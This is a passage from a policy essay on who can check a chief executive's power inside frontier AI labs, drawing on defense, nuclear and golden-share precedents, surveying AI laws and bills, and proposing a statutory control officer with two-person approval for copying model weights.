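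Anthropic's trust has a stronger legal position than the Ben & Jerry's directors had. The owner of Ben & Jerry's held all the votes and had only promised how it would use them, whereas Anthropic's trustees cast the Class T votes themselves. Delaware law also lets any stockholder or director ask a court to decide who validly holds a board seat. But the owner of Ben & Jerry's got around the directors by controlling who was eligible to serve, which makes it more worrying that the trust's fourth director needs another party's approval.

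### What would be a real test

These cases are too few and too unusual to show how often formal powers fail. People remember them because they ended in open conflict. No one hears about it when a chief executive drops a risky plan because the board would object, or when a trustee never objects because the stockholders might retaliate. OpenAI is the only one of the four cases in which a frontier lab's board used a power it already had, and that board made avoidable mistakes, so a better-prepared board might have won.

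A much better test would be a safety committee that halts a profitable release over the chief executive's objection. Suppose a lab expects a finished model to earn $2 billion a month, and the committee holds it back for three months while competitors release theirs. The company loses $6 billion in sales, and employees and investors can see the loss in the share price. The power holds if the model stays unreleased until the company meets the committee's conditions, and if the members keep their seats and their authority afterward. It fails if the company releases the model under another name, or if the committee gives way after a threat of resignations without new evidence about safety.

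Zico Kolter testified that the delays OpenAI's committee has already obtained met no resistance, so they did not test whether its power would hold in a dispute. A contested halt at OpenAI would overrule Altman directly, because Stokel-Walker notes that the company's own framework gives the chief executive or a delegate the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release. At Anthropic it is less clear who would order a halt. Kevin Frazier, the law professor who has studied its listing, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate in the prospectus for the board to decide such questions. The trust's directors might have to threaten to dismiss Dario Amodei to get one.

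Employees would again decide the outcome of a board fight. Anthropic's staff no longer depend on a private sale to cash out their shares, so a fight can't block their payout the way it threatened to at OpenAI. It could still lower the share price within minutes. However, if AI takes over more of the staff's work, a threat of mass resignation will put less pressure on a board.

The power to stop an insider needs a separate test, in which a board orders a chief executive to give up access to the strongest internal model and hand over the records of its use. The employees who control the accounts would have to carry out the order that day, even if the chief executive had hired them and told them to wait, so they would need to know whose order to follow, as Ridgway did in 1951.

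## Whether statute can fix the division inside a private company

A legislature could settle by law whose orders count inside a private company, as it has for the military. The United States already controls who may run some private firms, including defense contractors and nuclear power companies, without owning them. Private ownership therefore doesn't prevent a statutory division of power, and AI labs lack one because no legislature has written it.

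### Foreign-owned defense contractors

A company needs government clearance to work with classified information. Under the federal rule in eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, a company is ineligible if a foreign owner could use its influence to access that information or disrupt the work. The company becomes eligible once it agrees on safeguards with a federal security agency.

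The safeguards get stricter as the owner's power grows. If a foreign investor can't elect a director, a board resolution may be enough. An owner that controls the company can keep a minority of the board seats under a special security agreement. Under a proxy agreement, the owner hands its votes to US citizens the agency has approved.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) handles most military contractors. According to DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*, three proxy holders sit on the company's board and act independently of the foreign stockholders, with a few exceptions. The company still needs the owner's approval for a merger, a sale of most of its assets or a bankruptcy filing, and the owner keeps its claim on the profits. But even an owner with all the stock can't dismiss the chief executive or set the company's strategy.

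The foreign parent nominates the proxy holders and the government vets them (Holland & Knight, 2024). They must be "completely disinterested individuals" with no earlier involvement with the company or its owner. By that standard, most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors couldn't oversee OpenAI, because they also sit on the company's board. GAO, Congress's audit office, described the trustees' job as representing the Defense Department's interests.

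The agency's standard special security agreement also protects outside directors from dismissal. An owner can propose to remove a director, but the removal takes effect only when the agency has approved both the removal and a successor. If the Ben & Jerry's directors had been protected this way, Magnum could not have ended their terms by changing the bylaws.

A company that breaks its agreement can lose its eligibility for classified work. Under the version of the rules described in Squire Patton Boggs' *New DoD Rules Governing Facility Clearances* (2014), the government would also invalidate a company's clearance if a foreign purchase closed before the company had an acceptable agreement in place.

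These rules deal only with foreign influence, so an American founder who holds every vote in a cleared company needs no proxy holders. A company can also escape the rules by giving up classified work, though that may get harder. Covington's *Proposed Rule Issued to Implement Expanded FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements* (2026) describes a May 2026 proposal to extend the rules to many contractors that do only unclassified work.

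### Nuclear power companies

In 1954 Congress replaced the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and let private companies own reactors under license. Section 184 of the new act forbids anyone to transfer a license, directly or indirectly, unless the regulator consents in writing. The rule covers a change in control of the company holding the license, so anyone buying its parent company needs consent even if the reactor's legal owner stays the same.

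The regulator is now the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The utility Exelon needed the NRC's approval to split off its nuclear plants into a new company, Constellation. It applied in February 2021 and got approval that November. The owner of a nuclear plant keeps the profits and chooses the managers, but it can't sell control without the NRC's approval. The NRC can fine a company that breaks the rules or revoke its license, and a willful violation can be a crime.

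The NRC also allows only operators it has licensed to work a reactor's controls, and it requires a licensed senior operator to be in the control room whenever the reactor is running. In an emergency, staff may depart from the plant's license conditions to protect the public, but only if a licensed senior operator approves first. A chief executive without a license can't lawfully take the controls or give that approval. A separate federal law forbids nuclear companies from punishing workers for reporting safety problems or refusing to break nuclear safety law.

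Among the regimes that govern private companies, nuclear regulation comes closest to what an AI lab would need. It specifies who must approve a dangerous action, protects staff who refuse unlawful orders and requires outside consent to a change of control. But nuclear engineers understand their hazard much better than AI researchers understand theirs, and AI models, unlike reactors, can be copied onto another company's computers.

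### Golden shares in government hands

The US government got its golden share in U.S. Steel because the president can block foreign takeovers on national security grounds. The share pays no dividend, but it lets the president or a designee stop the company from moving its headquarters out of Pittsburgh, shifting production abroad or cutting the investment that Nippon Steel promised. U.S. Steel's charter gives these powers to Donald Trump by name while he is president, and afterward to the Treasury and Commerce departments.

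The government used this power within months. In September 2025 U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, but dropped the plan after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told its chief executive that the administration would not allow it. A court can undo an action taken without the required consent. U.S. Steel and Nippon Steel also signed a national security agreement, and breaking it can bring a fine of up to the value of the deal, about $15 billion.

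A single share can therefore carry great power over a company. eCFR's *Control* lists "a special share" among the ways to control a company under the foreign-investment rules. But U.S. Steel's golden share protects factories and jobs, and for now one politician can exercise or waive it.

Germany wrote a comparable veto into a statute. Under the Volkswagen Act of 1960, major stockholder decisions at the carmaker need more than 80 percent of the votes, and the state of Lower Saxony holds about 20 percent. The EU's highest court struck down parts of the act in 2007 but accepted a revised version in 2013. Unlike in the earlier example with the 85 percent threshold, stockholders can't change the Volkswagen threshold even by a unanimous vote, because only the German parliament can do so.

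| Regime | Who approves a change | What the owner loses | What a breach can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy agreement at a defense contractor | The security agency approves the proxy holders | Nearly all its voting power | Eligibility for classified work |
| Nuclear license | The NRC | The freedom to sell control | Fines, the license, prosecution |
| U.S. Steel's golden share | The president or a designee, later two departments | The freedom to move or cut production | A court order and very large fines |

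In each American case, the company needed the government to grant it classified contracts, a license or permission for a foreign purchase. The attorneys general had similar leverage over OpenAI because it was a charity. A lab that has American owners and was never a charity needs no general federal license to train a model, so Congress would have to create that requirement.

### AI laws already on the books

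California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its heaviest duties on companies that develop very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's internal governance and how it handles catastrophic risks, including those from using its own models internally, but each company decides who approves what.

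SB 53 can still give a voluntary division of power some legal force. If a lab put a two-person rule for access to model weights in its framework, breaking the rule could cost it up to $1 million. But the lab could delete the rule at any time, as long as it published the new framework and its reasons within 30 days.

SB 53 also forbids retaliation against staff who report a catastrophic danger, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed this group. The protection covers reports, so a safety manager who refuses to approve something legal but reports nothing could lose their job without the company breaking SB 53.

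Even staff whom the law protects may struggle to prove why they lost their jobs. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Neither outsiders nor colleagues deciding whether to object to the next launch can tell which account is right.

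New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, follows much of SB 53. It requires labs to report serious incidents within 72 hours, but it doesn't specify who inside a lab must approve anything and has no whistleblower section.

The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission can fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. A voluntary code of practice also asks companies to assign responsibility for these risks at every level, including the board, but each company still chooses who is responsible. The act normally requires at least two people to confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as facial recognition, before anyone acts on it. It has no such requirement before an executive copies a frontier model.

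President Trump's June 2026 executive order set up voluntary federal reviews of frontier models before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement. The same month, the Commerce Department nevertheless imposed export controls on Fable, an Anthropic model. LawAI criticized the department for using ad hoc powers not designed for frontier AI and for giving the company no due process, and it called for legislation.

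### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals on frontier AI that Congress had by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. In the July version, which Trahan has since revised, a new under secretary would write minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks and license outside verifiers (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026)). Those requirements could conceivably include a two-person rule, although her office's summary calls the rulemaking power "narrow". The July text also left out whistleblower protection, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.

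Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a lab releases an advanced model. This would create the leverage over labs that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has over nuclear companies. But an insider can misuse a model without releasing it.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, comes closer. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal as well as external use. It would also let a Commerce Department center require labs to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". A regulator could use that phrase to require several people's approval. But a chief executive who personally approved every use of a model would also be providing human oversight, and the danger from insiders is that the person overseeing the model is the one misusing it.

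| Law or proposal | Who must approve a dangerous action? | Is that person safe from dismissal? | Does a charter change need consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Whoever the company chooses | Only some staff, and only for reporting dangers | No |
| RAISE Act | Whoever the company chooses | No special protection | No |
| EU AI Act | Whoever the company chooses | Only for reporting breaches | No |
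| June 2026 order | Nobody | No | No |
| FRONTIER | Government can block a model | Not in the July version | None reported |
| MONITOR | Regulator, before release | None reported | None reported |
| SAFE AI | Government can block a model | None reported | None reported |

The bills reflect what campaigners have asked for. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other groups asked the Senate for binding government standards and independent audits, and asked it to leave stronger state laws alone. Their letter mentions whistleblower protection in passing and does not address who may give orders inside a lab. Rep. Sara Jacobs wants a law under which "Americans' safety never depends on a company's promise" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Anthropic's trust and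 OpenAI's safety committee are also company promises, and none of the three bills is known to protect them.

### A rule Congress could write

A statute could combine the NRC's control-room rule, the defense agency's protection for outside directors and section 184's consent requirement. It would apply to any company that trains models above a set size:

1. The company must have a control officer. Nobody may copy the weights of its strongest models out of their secured systems, use an unreleased model without leaving a record, or loosen the access rules unless the chief executive and the control officer both approve in writing.
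2. The board chooses the officer, who may own no stock in the company, and the regulator checks only for competence and conflicts of interest. The company can dismiss the officer only for misconduct or incapacity, and only after a federal judge agrees. A deputy has the same protection.
3. A change to the charter, a trust agreement or a contract that alters who can elect or remove directors has no effect until the regulator consents in writing.

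The officer could refuse but could not give orders, and anyone could still shut a model down without permission. A willful breach would be a crime, since a fine would do little to deter a lab worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

Under this rule, the chief executive with 510 of 1,000 votes could still replace the directors in a day, but the new board could not dismiss the control officer, and no stockholder vote could abolish the post. If the chief executive asked an engineer for an unrecorded copy of the weights, the engineer would know the order was illegal unless the officer had signed it. The company's computers should also require both approvals before releasing the weights, because an engineer who is frightened or agrees with the chief executive might obey anyway.

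The rule also needs less science than most of the proposals before Congress, because an inspector can check whether two people signed a form without knowing how dangerous the model is. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) criticizes a federal framework proposed by OpenAI because the framework's main requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, depend on methods that do not yet exist.

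A president could capture the regulator, pressuring it to approve a friendly lab's power grab or to withhold consent from a lab that refused to help with surveillance. The traditional protection is an independent commission whose members serve fixed terms, but it has weakened. In June 2025 Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission whose term had years left. That year the Supreme Court also let similar dismissals at other agencies take effect while lawsuits over them continued.

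The statute should therefore give the regulator very little to bargain with. It could let the regulator refuse consent only if the change would make it easier for one person to control the lab alone. The regulator would have 60 days to publish a decision with reasons. If it missed the deadline, a court would decide. Employees and state attorneys general could challenge an approval in court, and the company could challenge a refusal. The regulator could neither order the control officer to approve anything nor remove the officer.

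This would work fairly well against a president who wanted to punish a lab, since a judge could compare the refusal with the single permitted ground. It would work less well if the president and the chief executive were allies. They could agree on a compliant officer from the start, and the regulator's check for conflicts would do little to stop them. The officer's protection from dismissal would then make the appointment hard to undo.

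A lab could not avoid a federal statute by moving from Delaware to Nevada. It could try to move abroad, but the statute could cover any company that trains or runs large models on computers in the United States or sells access to them there. Few labs could give up both American data centers and American customers. A lab that kept its strongest model on foreign computers and sold it to nobody would escape the statute, and an insider there would also be the hardest to catch. Export controls on chips and model weights would help, but only if they were in place before the lab left.

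If the officer, a deputy and 20 staff cost $1 million each, the lab would pay $22 million a year. Delay could cost far more. The lab in the earlier example expected $2 billion a month from a new model, so each day's delay would cost about $67 million, three times the officer's annual budget. This is a good reason to restrict the rule to rare, dangerous actions and leave out ordinary releases.

The consent requirement would also slow fundraising, and a company that misses a good moment to sell shares can lose billions. Anthropic might have needed consent for both of its charter rewrites in the fall of 2026. But a regulator would then have had to ask in public who approves the trust's fourth director, and why.

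### The case for leaving structure to companies

Nobody yet knows which structure works best for dividing power inside an AI company. If Congress had legislated in early 2023, it might well have copied OpenAI's nonprofit board, which was then the best-known design. That November the board made its most important decision, firing Sam Altman as CEO, and he was reinstated within days. Congress may take decades to repeal a bad design that a company could abandon in months.

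*Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) is a lighter draft statute that relies on disclosure and the common law, under which courts hold companies responsible for harm. It includes a three-year national "learning period" to prevent a patchwork of precautionary rules. Disclosure would let investors, staff and customers compare labs' structures and put pressure on labs with weak ones. But three years is a long time in AI, and a lawsuit would not help much if an insider had already used a model to gain political power.

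A statutory officer could also become a formality. An officer who gets 200 requests a week will probably start signing them without reading them, and the signature will make each request look safer than it is. The list of actions that need approval therefore has to be short, but legislators tend to lengthen such lists.

Labs may also shape the law to suit themselves. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent. A weak federal law on corporate structure could do similar damage if it overrode state law, including the powers that Delaware and California used against OpenAI's 2024 plan. None of the three current bills overrides stronger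 state laws, so for now a state could try a rule on corporate structure first.

These objections are strongest against the third part of the sketched rule, because it gives officials influence over how a company organizes itself, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows how they might use that influence. The objections are much weaker against the first two parts, because a lab could keep its trust, its foundation or its founder's extra votes and still need a second signature before anyone copied the weights.

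A lab could also try those two parts now, by giving a control officer a long contract and programming its computers to require both approvals. Congress would then have some evidence on cost and delay before it legislated. But the board could still dismiss the officer and pay damages, because courts rarely force a company to keep employing someone it wants to fire.
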